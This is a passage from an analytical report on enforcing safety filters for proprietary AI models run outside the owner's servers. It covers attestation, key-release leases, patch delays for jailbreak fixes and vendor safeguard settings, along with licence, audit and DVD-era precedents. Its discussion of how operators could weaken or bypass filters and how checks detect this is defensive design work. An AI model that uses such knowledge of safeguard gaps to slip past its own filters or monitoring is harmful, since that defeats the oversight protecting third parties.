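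The clause doesn't cover the filters on Google's own Gemini models. On this product, Google offers the generative models in its Agent Platform API only where Google operates the system, and it supplies them as a service, so customers may not download them. The clause is a useful example of what an owner could write into a licence.

Google's operating rules allow more time than its contract does. Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* requires the people running the system to apply a new feature or minor version within 60 days of publication, and by 120 days at the latest. It asks them to apply patches "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. A site that has fallen behind may skip patches but must install every minor version in order, so catching up takes more work.

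These deadlines run only from the date Google publishes a release, and each release covers the whole platform. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026) list changes to networking, storage, databases and virtual machines in one bundle, with no entry about safety filters. A filter fix shipped this way would wait for the next bundle. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.9.14 release notes* (2024) date that patch to 10 June 2024, and its *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.9.18 release notes* (2024) date that patch to 9 October, so Google issued four patches in 121 days, or about one a month.

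The longest time between the discovery of a hole and its repair at the last site is

exposure = time to build the fix + wait for the next release + time allowed for installation

The table assumes the owner takes a week to build the fix and has just missed a monthly release. In the last two rows, the sites have a network connection, so the owner can send the fix immediately.

| Arrangement | Build | Wait for release | Install | Longest exposure |
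|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day clause | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days | 67 days |
| Google's operating rules, normal limit | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days | 97 days |
| Google's operating rules, latest date | 7 days | 30 days | 120 days | 157 days |
| 24-hour lease, old version withdrawn when the fix is ready | 7 days | none | 1 day | 8 days |
| 24-hour lease, old version withdrawn at once | none | none | 1 day | 1 day, then about 6 days with no model |

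A hospital sending 10,000 requests a day would put 670,000 of them through the faulty filter in 67 days, and 80,000 in eight. The owner needs much of the eight days to build the fix, and a shorter lease doesn't reduce that time. The owner can avoid handling requests with the faulty filter during that time only by stopping the model until the filter is fixed, which would leave the hospital without the model for most of a week. That might be right for a jailbreak that reliably produces weapons recipes, but it would be hard to justify for one that produces rude poems.

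The figures in the first three rows are also only promises. A site that misses the deadline breaks its contract, but its old software keeps running. Google disclaims liability for harm caused by a customer not installing a release, which gives the customer a reason to install it promptly but does not force it to.

### Carrying an update in by hand

An update for an isolated site has to contain everything a connected site would fetch. The owner signs a package with the new filter, reference values and minimum version, along with current data for checking the processors and GPUs. Someone carries it in on a disk. The operator scans the disk, tries the new version on a spare server with a harmless sample key, registers the new values and restarts the service.

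The owner can request a receipt by putting a fresh random number in the package. The updated server produces signed evidence containing that number, which the courier brings back. The receipt proves that the new version ran at the site after the owner made the package, but the operator could still be running the old version on another machine.

A lease from an on-site broker doesn't shorten the delay. The server may attest every 24 hours, but the broker compares the evidence with the list from the courier's last delivery, so the lease doesn't reflect any later changes to the list.

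The owner can instead tie filter updates to something the site needs. If the owner licenses the model by the token and sends refills on disk, each refill can specify a minimum filter version, and the program can withhold the tokens until it has loaded that version. A hospital that uses a million tokens a day and gets 30 million a month would run out soon after it stopped installing filters. Until then, it could use an outdated filter only on the tokens left from its last refill.

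### Who may change the filter

An owner can argue that it needs to be able to change the filter remotely because nobody can know, when signing the licence, which weaknesses people will find. A public jailbreak would also mostly harm people who aren't party to the licence. In the Fable 5 case, an owner bound by the 30-day clause might have had to wait until mid-August 2026 for the last site to be safe.

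A foreign government can strongly object that an owner able to replace the filter overnight can also make the model refuse a ministry's legitimate work, and that an owner able to refuse a lease renewal can switch off a public service. The owner's own government may also force that decision. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide. A hospital abroad running either model on a 24-hour lease could have lost it by the next evening, despite having done nothing wrong.

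Customers who fear this can choose an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. AI Central reports that within a day of the order, the Chinese company Zhipu AI announced a new open-weight model and presented the ban as evidence that international customers couldn't rely on American models. An owner that insists on too much control may lose customers to a model that doesn't require a filter.

The US military has raised the same objection against an American company. In March 2026 the Department of War (the renamed defence department) declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over terms of use. An internal memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its Claude models "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

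According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the government department in the case has deployed it. A monitor in the government version gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Changing the model requires training a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it.

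An appeals court, ruling under a different statute, sided with the department in September 2026. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch. The court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government's lawyer had raised the same worry, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

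The ruling weakens the case for settling the matter by cutting the owner's remote access. The department had already cut that access and still depended on Anthropic for the next version. OpenAI instead promised to keep updating its classifiers on classified networks, which lets it respond to new jailbreaks but gives the customer more reason to worry about unwanted changes.

The key-release policy could require both the owner and the hospital to sign every new filter, which would stop the owner from imposing a filter and the hospital from weakening one. Confidential Containers already allows one party to supply the reference values and another to administer the key broker. However, a two-signature rule lets the hospital block an urgent fix by doing nothing. To prevent this, the contract could let the owner withdraw an old filter alone if the flaw concerns a short list of subjects, such as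 chemical and biological weapons, while still requiring the hospital's consent to forbid any new subject.

The contract should also specify who may stop the service in an emergency. In its table for Kubernetes, NVIDIA asks for a record of who disabled key release, why, what this affected and how recovery will be approved. In its table for virtual machines, it asks for "documented authority", which the two parties have to define themselves.

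A service can keep running in a limited form after a filter is withdrawn. Anthropic briefly sent some risky Fable 5 prompts to a less advanced model while it worked on the new safeguards. The hospital's program could do something similar, such as answering only scheduling and billing questions until the new filter arrives.

The customer also needs a way to check a new classifier before agreeing to it, because the classifier's hash doesn't show what it blocks. The hospital could run the old and new filters over a week of its own past requests, inside the TEE so that no data leaves the building, and compare the refusals. If the old filter blocked 35 of 70,000 requests and the new one blocked 900, mostly about abortion drugs, the hospital would have good reason to withhold its signature. The comparison wouldn't cover questions that its staff haven't asked yet.

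## Which safeguards ship with commercial models outside the owner's own servers

To compare an old filter with a new one, a hospital must know that its model has a filter and where the filter runs. Companies that sell proprietary models for use on other people's machines explain at length how they protect the weights and the customer's data, but most publish much less about filters.

The table compares the products on five questions. "Not stated" means that the product documents discussed below don't cover the question, so the product may still have the feature.

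| Product | Where the weights run | Who operates the machines | Does the key to the weights depend on attestation? | Where the filter runs, and who can change it | What the model owner can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) connected | Customer's premises, in confidential VMs | Customer maintains the hardware; Google manages the software | Google requires continuous attestation; key release not stated | Not stated | An attestation signal; prompts stay on the customer's network |
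| Gemini on GDC air-gapped | Isolated site | Google | Not stated | Tools to detect harmful content; location and settings not stated | Nothing remotely |
| Gemini with Cirrascale | Cirrascale's or the customer's infrastructure | Cirrascale runs the platform | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI models with Dell | Customer's premises | Not stated | Confidential computing protects the weights; key release not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
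| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Infrastructure that Cohere manages | Cohere | No key to the weights described | Not stated | Model name, traffic volume, timing and performance |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Not stated | Classifiers, location not stated; only vetted customers get looser versions | For Fable 5 at launch, all prompts and answers |
| OpenAI's proprietary models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Not stated | Classifiers flag traffic; location and settings not stated | Not stated; Amazon keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days |

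### Gemini on other people's premises

Gemini on GDC connected is the product closest to the hospital's arrangement. The customer buys and maintains the server, while Google supplies, installs and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Google Cloud's *How it works* specifies a single hardware configuration, a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and a Google technician has to visit to set up the software. The customer gives Google the server's service tag in advance, and Google uses the order information to set up attestation, so it knows which customer the server belongs to.

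The server has to stay connected to the internet to keep attesting to Google. If attestation stops for more than 30 minutes in a row, the confidential VMs shut down until it resumes. A server producing 500 tokens a second could generate about 900,000 tokens between losing its connection and shutting down, slightly less than the hospital's daily allowance.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes the confidential VMs and attestation as protection for weights and prompts, but does not explain how the weights are decrypted. The server might receive the key only after attestation, as in NVIDIA's reference designs, or Google might use the attestation signal only to decide whether VMs that already hold the weights may keep running.

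Google does not mention a content filter in any of these documents. The sample requests in Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* include a model name, messages and a streaming option, but no safety settings. The product could run a filter with fixed settings inside the confidential VMs, run a filter somewhere else, or rely on the model's refusal training. Continuous attestation would stop the customer from removing the filter only in the first case.

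According to the same instructions, the customer's administrators create the accounts that may use the model and assign their roles. Each login token lasts 12 hours, and the customer has to generate it from a machine on the same local network as the server. A rule limiting the model to hospital staff would therefore depend on accounts the hospital manages.

The instructions cover Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on newer Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* adds that the servers use attestation and a secure BIOS (the software that starts the machine), but neither company describes a filter.

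Google can't monitor the air-gapped version in the same way because the system is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's *Protect sensitive data with GDC Air-Gapped*. Any attestation would need an on-site verifier, and Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview*, which introduces the models on this system, doesn't describe one. The US government has authorised the air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret work, according to Shirodkar's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (2025).

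SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Gemini on GDC came with built-in tools for detecting harmful content, along with audit logs. The detection tools are some evidence of a filter, but they may not block what they detect, and Google's own overview mentions neither function.

The customer may still find it hard to remove a filter from the air-gapped version, because Google's terms limit its generative models to systems that Google operates. The customer's staff would then have no administrator login to change the software. They would have physical access to the building, so protecting the filter would depend on Google's staff and locked cabinets as well as any attestation.

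Cirrascale, a company that provides and manages AI hardware, adds a third party by offering Gemini on GDC in connected and air-gapped forms. It handles performance tuning, scaling and "ongoing optimization". It tells customers both that Gemini runs on "your own infrastructure" and that it runs "directly inside Cirrascale infrastructure", so a buyer would have to ask which company holds the machines and what Cirrascale's engineers can change. An engineer tuning a server might replace the program that calls a filter, and Cirrascale doesn't mention attestation or filters.

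### SpaceXAI's models on Dell servers

SpaceXAI's arrangement with Dell would put proprietary Grok weights in the customer's own data centre. In May 2026 NVIDIA wrote that SpaceXAI "will" bring its latest models to Dell's systems, where confidential computing would protect both the weights and the customer's data. Dell told customers they could connect the models to their own data sources without paying per token for a cloud model. NVIDIA now describes the two companies' use of the technology in the present tense but names no customer.

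Dell markets confidential computing as protection for data and weights while they are in use. But neither Dell nor NVIDIA explains who would operate the servers, who would write the key-release policy, or whether any filter would come with the model.

SpaceXAI's enterprise *Terms of Service*, published on the x.ai website, require customers to follow an acceptable-use policy that the company may update. Neither Dell nor NVIDIA says whether that policy would apply to models on Dell servers.

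Dell's announcement also includes a different arrangement with OpenAI, whose coding agent, Codex, will connect to data that customers keep on Dell systems. The two companies will also explore connecting Codex to Dell's AI servers, but Dell doesn't say that OpenAI's proprietary weights will move there.

### Cohere's encrypted vault

Cohere uses attestation to protect the customer from Cohere. Its Model Vault Encrypted, which is in beta, runs models in confidential VMs on Cohere-managed infrastructure. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a program on the customer's side checks the attestation measurements before it sends any data.

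The hospital's arrangement works in the opposite direction, with the model owner checking the operator's machine before releasing the weights. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* lists keys that encrypt memory and traffic, but no key to the weights. Cohere has less need for a weights key because it runs the service itself. Cohere's *Supported Models* also includes families such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anybody can download.

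Cohere publishes the vault's source code and builds it reproducibly, so a customer could check whether the image includes a filter. Neither these documents nor Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* mentions a filter.

The customer performs the check, so a customer who preferred an unfiltered vault could accept its measurements. To enforce a filter, Cohere would need to check the measurements itself or make the vault refuse to load the model without the filter.

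Cohere says that no debugging or support route bypasses the protected boundary. If someone used a vault to plan a poisoning, Cohere might notice unusual traffic but could not read their questions.

### Filter settings depend on the seller

Customers who buy a model through a cloud service often choose some filter settings themselves. According to Google Cloud, Gemini on its platform has two kinds of filter that run independently of the model. Customers can't change the fixed filters, which block a few kinds of output, including child sexual abuse material. Configurable filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and are off unless the customer turns them on.

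Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that customers who turn on the configurable filters also set the blocking thresholds. A promise to supply "Gemini's filters" would therefore guarantee little about the dangerous-content category. If the hospital's licence required that filter, the owner would have to put a minimum setting in the measured files. Otherwise, the hospital could satisfy the licence with the filter installed but switched off. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes the fixed filters as a baseline and presents further tools for customers who need more.

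The same model can also have different settings on different clouds. Cohere's Command models have "safety modes", including strict and the more permissive contextual. Cohere's *Safety modes* states that customers can't choose "OFF" with Command R7B or newer models, and that Command A works the same way as Command R7B. But Oracle's *Cohere Command A (New)* lists "Off" as a third option for Command A on Oracle's cloud.

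Oracle describes a safety mode as an instruction added to the model's input, so choosing "Off" removes that instruction but does not change the model's refusal training. An owner who wanted the strict mode on the hospital's server would need measured code that adds the instruction to every request, including requests that ask for another mode. Measuring the weights and the server program would not ensure this if the program let each caller choose the mode.

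Amazon runs another set of safeguards on Amazon Bedrock. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tells public-sector customers that refusals can come from a model's training, its owner's terms of use, or Bedrock's own abuse detection. According to AWS's *Abuse detection*, Amazon may run classifiers on other companies' models, including versions that customers have fine-tuned. These classifiers protect a model owner's interests only as far as Amazon's rules match the owner's.

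### What Anthropic asked Amazon's customers to share

Until June 2026, customers' prompts to Claude models on Bedrock stayed inside Amazon's systems. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that to use Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them.

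Amazon enforced this condition in software. Each customer account has a data-retention mode, and according to AWS's *Data retention*, accounts in the `none` or `default` mode could not use the new models. Customers had to set the mode to `provider_data_share`. AWS says nothing changed for older Claude models.

This resembles a key-release policy because the model owner sets a condition for access. But Amazon's software checks the condition at each request, so Anthropic relies on Amazon to apply it. The check uses no hardware proof, and the condition concerns the customer's account rather than the program running the model.

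The amount of customer traffic Amazon keeps depends on who owns the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days. For OpenAI's proprietary models, it keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, and eligible customers can ask it to keep none. If a hospital sent 10,000 requests a day, Amazon could hold 300,000 of them under the Fable rule. Under the OpenAI rule, Amazon would keep 1,500 of them if classifiers flagged one request in 200.

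Keeping every request lets investigators find the Monday and Wednesday questions that each looked harmless alone. It also leaves 298,500 more requests on file, some of which may contain patients' details.

Anthropic has extended the stricter rules to newer models. AWS (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", which means that additional retention, review and access policies apply on every cloud that offers it. AWS also says these policies apply in its region for US government customers.

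Amazon and Anthropic have announced a possible compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under it, customers who qualify will be able to use Covered Models, and their data will stay in a part of the cloud that they themselves control. The five questions in the table apply to this system too, especially who can change the software that checks for misuse. If the customer can replace that software, Anthropic would need attestation or some other check to know that it is still running.

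### One model with several levels of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a clear example of a model owner selling the same model under different restrictions. Fable 5 has safety classifiers, and AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5, which is available to a small group of customers, as "the same model without those safety classifiers". According to AWS, when a Fable 5 user sends a harmful prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

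The September 2026 versions follow the same pattern. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and that Anthropic offers it only to certain US organisations. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a refusal from Fable 5.1 on Bedrock can come with a billing credit that the customer can use to retry the request on Opus 5 or Opus 4.8.

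Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic applies the restrictions as a configuration while the model runs, separately from the weights. This makes commercial sense because the owner can serve two groups of customers without training two models. It also means a hash of the weights can't show which version someone is using.

Suppose an owner licensed the same model in this way to the hospital, with a toxin filter, and to a government laboratory that studies antidotes, with a looser filter. If the key-release policy checked only the weights and the server program, the hospital could load the laboratory's settings and still receive the key. The policy therefore has to check the safeguard configuration too.

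It also has to link each configuration to the right customer. In the same plain notation as the hospital's earlier policy, with invented hashes, the rule might be:

```
Release the key only if:
  (customer = hospital    AND  safeguard settings = 3fd0…)
  OR
  (customer = laboratory  AND  safeguard settings = b72c…)
```

An owner might instead write one list of approved customers and another of approved settings. That would allow four combinations, including the hospital using the laboratory's looser filter. The attestation would be valid because the customer and the settings are each on an approved list, even though the owner never approved them together.

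Encrypting the weights with a different key for each customer would reduce the damage from such a mistake. The hospital's key would have its own policy listing only the hospital's settings, so a mistake in the laboratory's policy would not open the hospital's file. The owner would have to store and deliver two encrypted copies of a very large file, but this would cost little compared with the servers.

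The configuration needs to cover everything that decides how the safeguards behave:

- the classifier and its blocking threshold
- the subjects that it blocks
- what happens after it blocks a request
- any record that goes to the owner, and how long the owner keeps it

If a blocked request goes to an older model, as with Fable 5, the hospital also needs that model on its own server, with enough GPU memory to run it. The older model has its own weights, key and settings, and the owner has to decide whether its answers pass through the filter. An owner who doesn't want to supply a second model can have the program refuse the request.

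Separate configurations make it easier to change a customer's permissions. If the hospital later opened an approved poisons unit, the owner could add the looser settings to the policy for one server without sending new weights. But everyone who could log in to that server would get the looser filter, so the program would also have to check which users belonged to the unit.

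## What licence contracts and audit rights can do

If the hospital opens a poisons unit with a looser filter, the model owner will want to know that only the unit's staff use that server and that they use the answers to treat patients. Software can check a login, but not who is at the keyboard or what happens to an answer afterwards. A contract can give the owner the right to ask the hospital about both, inspect its records and end the licence.

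### Google's air-gapped terms, clause by clause

Google can't remotely monitor a site that runs its air-gapped cloud, so it depends heavily on its contract there. Google adds its Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI, a separate document, to the acceptable-use policy in the customer's agreement, so a forbidden use breaches that agreement. The service terms give Google different powers over different kinds of conduct.

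| Conduct | What Google needs before it acts | What the service terms let Google do |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a competing product with the AI service or its output | Suspicion | Suspend or end use of the AI service at once |
| Extracting parts of a model, for example by prompting for its training data | Suspicion | Suspend or end use of the AI service at once |
| Using output to replace a Google model or improve a similar one | Suspicion | Suspend or end use of the generative service at once |
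| Putting the generative service on a website likely to attract under-18s | Suspicion | Suspend or end use of the generative service at once |
| Failing to protect the software and models | A breach | Suspend or end use of Google's models at once |
| Clinical use | Depends on the main agreement | No separate power |
| Anything else that the Prohibited Use Policy forbids | Depends on the main agreement | No separate power |

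The first three rows protect Google from copying and competition. Google could cut off a hospital it suspected of training a rival chatbot, but if it suspected the hospital's staff of asking about nerve agents, it would have to rely on the main agreement for a remedy.

Some main agreements do include a right to suspend. Google's master agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, covers Google's ordinary cloud services but not the air-gapped product. It lets Google immediately suspend a customer that breaches its use restrictions, which cover "high risk activities" such as making weapons. Google needs an actual breach, whereas suspicion is enough under the rival chatbot's terms.

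The air-gapped terms also make customers solely responsible for the output if they modify or switch off safety filters, where the service allows this. An owner that wanted a mandatory filter would instead need a clause that makes removing the filter a breach and a reason to withhold the key.

The security duties are much more detailed. The customer must limit access to the software and models to a reasonable number of "Designated Persons" who need it to deploy or maintain the system. Only they may copy, download or change the files. Google expects digital measures such as access logs, limits on external storage devices and intrusion detection. It also expects physical measures such as locked rooms, building surveillance, escorts for visitors and a record of who has had custody of each machine. Chip makers exclude most physical attacks from their guarantees, so the physical measures address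 a risk that attestation does not.

However, these terms protect the model's files and don't control how people use the model. A doctor who types a question doesn't need to be a Designated Person, because she never handles the files.

The duty to report incidents has the same limit. The customer must tell Google promptly, with no deadline in hours, when it learns that an unauthorised person has gained access to the software or models, or that someone has unlawfully altered them. If an administrator tampered with a filter inside Google's software, this duty would probably apply once the customer's management found out, but Google would depend on management to report it. The duty would not apply if a user got the model to give a toxin recipe through prompting, because the files would be intact.

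### What Google may verify

The security section applies the "Reporting Verification" provisions of the customer's main agreement, but the service terms do not set out what those provisions allow. An earlier edition, which Google last modified in June 2024, described similar rights over downloaded software. Customers had to provide a detailed written report of their use and reasonable help in checking it, and Google could audit them periodically. General cloud terms from Google (2021) gave customers 30 days to send such a report after a written request. The current air-gapped terms no longer contain the 2024 paragraph, so Google's rights depend on each customer's main agreement.

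Even the 2024 wording would fit today's Gemini models poorly, because it covered "Software" and Google now supplies its generative models on this system only as a service, which the terms distinguish from software. The current reference to verification covers the models, but only for the security duties. Google could therefore request security records, such as the server room's visitor log, more easily than a sample of users' prompts.

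Google's staff operate the system wherever Gemini runs on it, but Google's support guidelines for the air-gapped product let customers control access to their data and tell them to keep it out of support requests. The service terms count the model's answers as customer data too. Google may therefore have the right to act on a suspicion but little information on which to base one.

When a partner company supplies the air-gapped system, Google's terms put the partner in the customer's place, so the partner owes Google the security measures and incident reports. The partner needs its own contract with the hospital to obtain them. A common clause can stop the model owner from enforcing that second contract directly. The GSA agreement, for example, gives no rights to anyone outside it unless it expressly says so. An owner selling through partners should therefore insist that each partner's contract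 with its customer expressly lets the owner enforce the safeguard and audit clauses.

### Audit and termination clauses elsewhere

NVIDIA (2026) sets out its audit rights in the terms for its confidential computing software, which attests GPUs. Customers must keep records of their production use during the subscription and for at least three years after. NVIDIA or an independent auditor may inspect these records during business hours, at most once a year unless it has already found non-compliance. If the customer underpaid by more than 5% or otherwise materially broke the agreement, it pays the reasonable cost of the audit.

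The clause covers compliance in general, but much of its detail concerns money. NVIDIA's terms for its AI products show why that matters for acceptable use. They restrict emotion recognition and let NVIDIA request usage reports up to once a month. The reports list the software in use, the quantity, the dates and anything else NVIDIA reasonably needs to calculate its fees, so a company could file accurate reports while breaking the restriction on emotion recognition.

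Annual audits also leave long gaps. Someone who misused a model the week after an inspection would normally have almost a year to lose or rewrite the records before the next one.

The contracts are weaker still when the customer is a government. Under the GSA agreement, either party may normally terminate if the other fails to fix a material breach within 30 days, but this right doesn't apply if the customer is a US federal agency. The agreement also incorporates the standard federal disputes clause, which requires a contractor to keep performing while a dispute is pending. It isn't clear how a company could both obey that clause and use its right to suspend the service immediately.

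The reseller Carahsoft publishes another set of Google's public-sector terms. For Google's main cloud platform, they let Google suspend a customer over acceptable use only if the customer has received notice and failed to fix the problem, and the suspension must be as narrow and short as possible. The matching clause for Google Workspace, the company's office software, has only the word "Reserved" in place of that ground for suspension. Google may update its acceptable-use policy only if the change has no material adverse effect on the customer's rights. An owner with terms like these would have trouble imposing a stricter classifier on a customer that objected.

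### Contract and software on six points

| | Licence contract | Attestation and measured software |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Someone learns of a possible breach | A measurement that doesn't match, a spent quota or a high filter score |
| What it can observe | Whatever the customer must record or disclose, including paper files and interviews | The software, its settings and the text that passes through the model |
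| Speed | Days for a suspension, often years for a lawsuit | Immediate for a blocked answer; up to one lease for a withdrawn key |
| Reach over purpose and later use | As wide as the wording, if someone discovers the breach | Only what shows in the text |
| Force against a state | Depends on the governing law, the state's legal immunity and its interest in future business | Lasts until the state opens the hardware; the owner can still withhold new versions |
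| Proof left behind | Reports, letters and auditors' findings | Signed records of which software received the key, and when |

Attestation records can make an audit much stronger. With a one-hour lease, a server that runs all year leaves 8,760 renewals in the key broker's log, each of which can record the filter version. An auditor can then check whether the hospital installed version 13 in March instead of taking its word for it. If the hospital blames a missing week of usage records on a broken server, but the log shows that the server renewed its lease throughout that week, the auditor has reason to investigate.

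If the hospital runs the broker, its staff might edit the log before the auditor arrives. To make such edits detectable, the broker can keep a running hash of its entries, as Parno and colleagues' system does for requests. The hospital sends the owner the latest value each month, or hands it to the courier at an isolated site. If anyone later changes an old entry, the recalculated hash will no longer match the value the owner holds. The hash can't reveal an event that the broker never recorded, so the owner also needs the broker to run measured software.

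The contract has to permit the use of attestation records for audits. NVIDIA's attestation services collect device evidence and may collect information that identifies each GPU. NVIDIA lists its purposes as providing the product, security, debugging and troubleshooting, but not auditing, and it promises to delete data that it no longer needs for those purposes. A model owner should state in the licence that attestation records may serve as audit evidence and how long both sides must keep them. If the licence requires the customer to delete everything when it ends, it needs an exception for the logs.

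An audit can also test terms that software can't enforce, such as the rule that a person must review any refusal of treatment. Suppose the hospital skipped this review in a share q of its refusals. An auditor who picks n case files at random finds at least one skipped review with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the hospital skipped 5% of reviews, an auditor who checked 60 files would have a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped review. If it skipped 1%, the chance would be only 45%, and the auditor would need to check about 300 files to reach 95%. The hospital's staff could sign reviews that nobody carried out, although 40 signatures within two minutes would look suspicious.

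Software gives the owner a faster remedy than a lawsuit, but the contract has to authorise it. An owner that refuses to renew a lease without a contractual right to refuse may be in breach and owe the hospital damages. Under the terms that Carahsoft publishes, even an owner with a 24-hour lease would have to give notice and wait for the customer to fix the problem. A requirement to keep suspensions narrow favours designs that can stop part of a service, for example by withdrawing the poisons unit's looser settings without affecting the rest of the hospital.

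A failed attestation is weak evidence that anyone broke the licence, since a routine firmware update can cause one. The contract could require the customer to explain the failure within a day or two, and reserve stronger measures for a customer that doesn't answer or whose explanation fails.

NVIDIA's terms contain a small example of a contract compensating for a technical weakness. Some customers store copies of NVIDIA's attestation results and reference data, as isolated sites must. A stored copy doesn't show whether NVIDIA has since revoked a result, so the terms require these customers to promptly pass on any revocation to their own users, with instructions for fixing any security problem.

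### The precedent of DVDs and Blu-ray

Film studios have combined licences and encryption in this way since the 1990s. Disc players need secret keys to decrypt films, and the body that controls the keys issues them only to manufacturers that sign its licence. The licence's compliance rules govern what a player may do with a decrypted film, such as which outputs may carry it and whether the owner may copy it. Its robustness rules set how difficult it must be to defeat those restrictions. Several licences grade the difficulty by the attacker's tools. A screwdriver, a soldering iron or an ordinary debugging program must not be enough, and an attacker with professional equipment should succeed only with difficulty.

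The compliance rule in the hospital's licence would require every answer to pass through the toxin filter. The robustness rules would require an approved processor with current firmware. Attestation would let the model's owner check much of this remotely, which studios couldn't do with DVD players in people's homes.

The third element is key revocation. Blu-ray's protection system, AACS, puts a block of data on each disc from which every player whose keys have not been revoked can calculate the disc's key. If someone extracts a player's keys, the administrators can change the block on future discs so that those keys no longer work on them, though they still open every older disc.

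Hobbyists defeated these systems repeatedly. In 1999 programmers published DeCSS, which decrypted DVDs using a key taken from a software player whose maker had protected it badly. The encryption was so weak that others soon worked out many more keys, which made revocation pointless. AACS had a much stronger design, but by early 2007 hobbyists had extracted keys from software players. The administrators revoked the keys and made users update their players. About a week before discs with the new keys reached the shops, hobbyists reported that they had found a replacement key.

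HDCP, which protects video sent over the cable between a player and a television, failed more completely. In 2010 someone published its master key, which let anybody generate valid keys for nonexistent devices, so revoking individual devices achieved very little. The theft of a model owner's signing key would do similar damage if the key-release policy accepted any image with a valid signature.

The contracts had some success against known companies, but enforcement was slow. In 2004 the DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses the DVD system, sued Kaleidescape, a licensee whose home server stored copies of its customers' DVDs. The trial judge ruled for Kaleidescape in 2007, finding that the technical specification in dispute wasn't part of the contract. An appeals court reversed this in 2009, the association won an injunction in 2012, and the two sides settled in 2014. A model owner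 can avoid a dispute over whether the filter's specification is part of the licence by attaching it and having both parties sign it.

The film licences gave manufacturers a reason to comply, because a manufacturer without keys couldn't sell players, but they did not bind anonymous hobbyists who had signed nothing. A model owner is in a better position in one respect, since it may have 30 licensed sites instead of millions of players in private homes, and can revoke one without inconveniencing the rest. However, a single leak does as much harm to a model as to a film.

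### Agreements with governments

Public law can add force that a private licence lacks. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, along with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that the two companies developed in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. The agreement covers security, trade rules and responsible use of AI. The companies described it as binding but did not publish its text when they announced it.

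Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the following month that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Most countries have signed a treaty requiring their courts to recognise foreign arbitration awards, so Microsoft could pursue G42's assets abroad without depending on Emirati courts. That makes the arrangement considerably stronger than an ordinary licence with a company close to its own government. Arbitration would help less against the state itself, which could claim immunity for many of its assets.

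Smith also said that nobody could yet encrypt model weights during use and that promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted access. The agreement was thus meant to provide some of the protection that attested hardware might later provide.

General rules go less far. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. In May 2025, before most of the requirements took effect, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models concerned who could have access and didn't prescribe safeguards for deployments abroad.

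The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties still apply when a partner hosts the model. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer whose framework promises classifiers in every deployment would therefore have to keep them on a partner's servers too. Neither law requires a specific filter or attestation.

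The AI Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The licence may therefore be the only source of a European defence ministry's duty to keep the owner's filter running on an isolated server.

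## Cases in which terms of use were tested

Four public cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far a supplier can rely on a customer's promise to follow its terms. One involves Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, and the other three involve the US Department of War's dealings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

These four cases are public because journalists, a court or the companies themselves published details. They can't show how often breaches happen, because customers who keep to their terms and customers who break them undetected both go unreported. Much of the contract text is also secret. The cases are better evidence of how a supplier (the company that provides the model or cloud service) learns of a problem and what it can do next.

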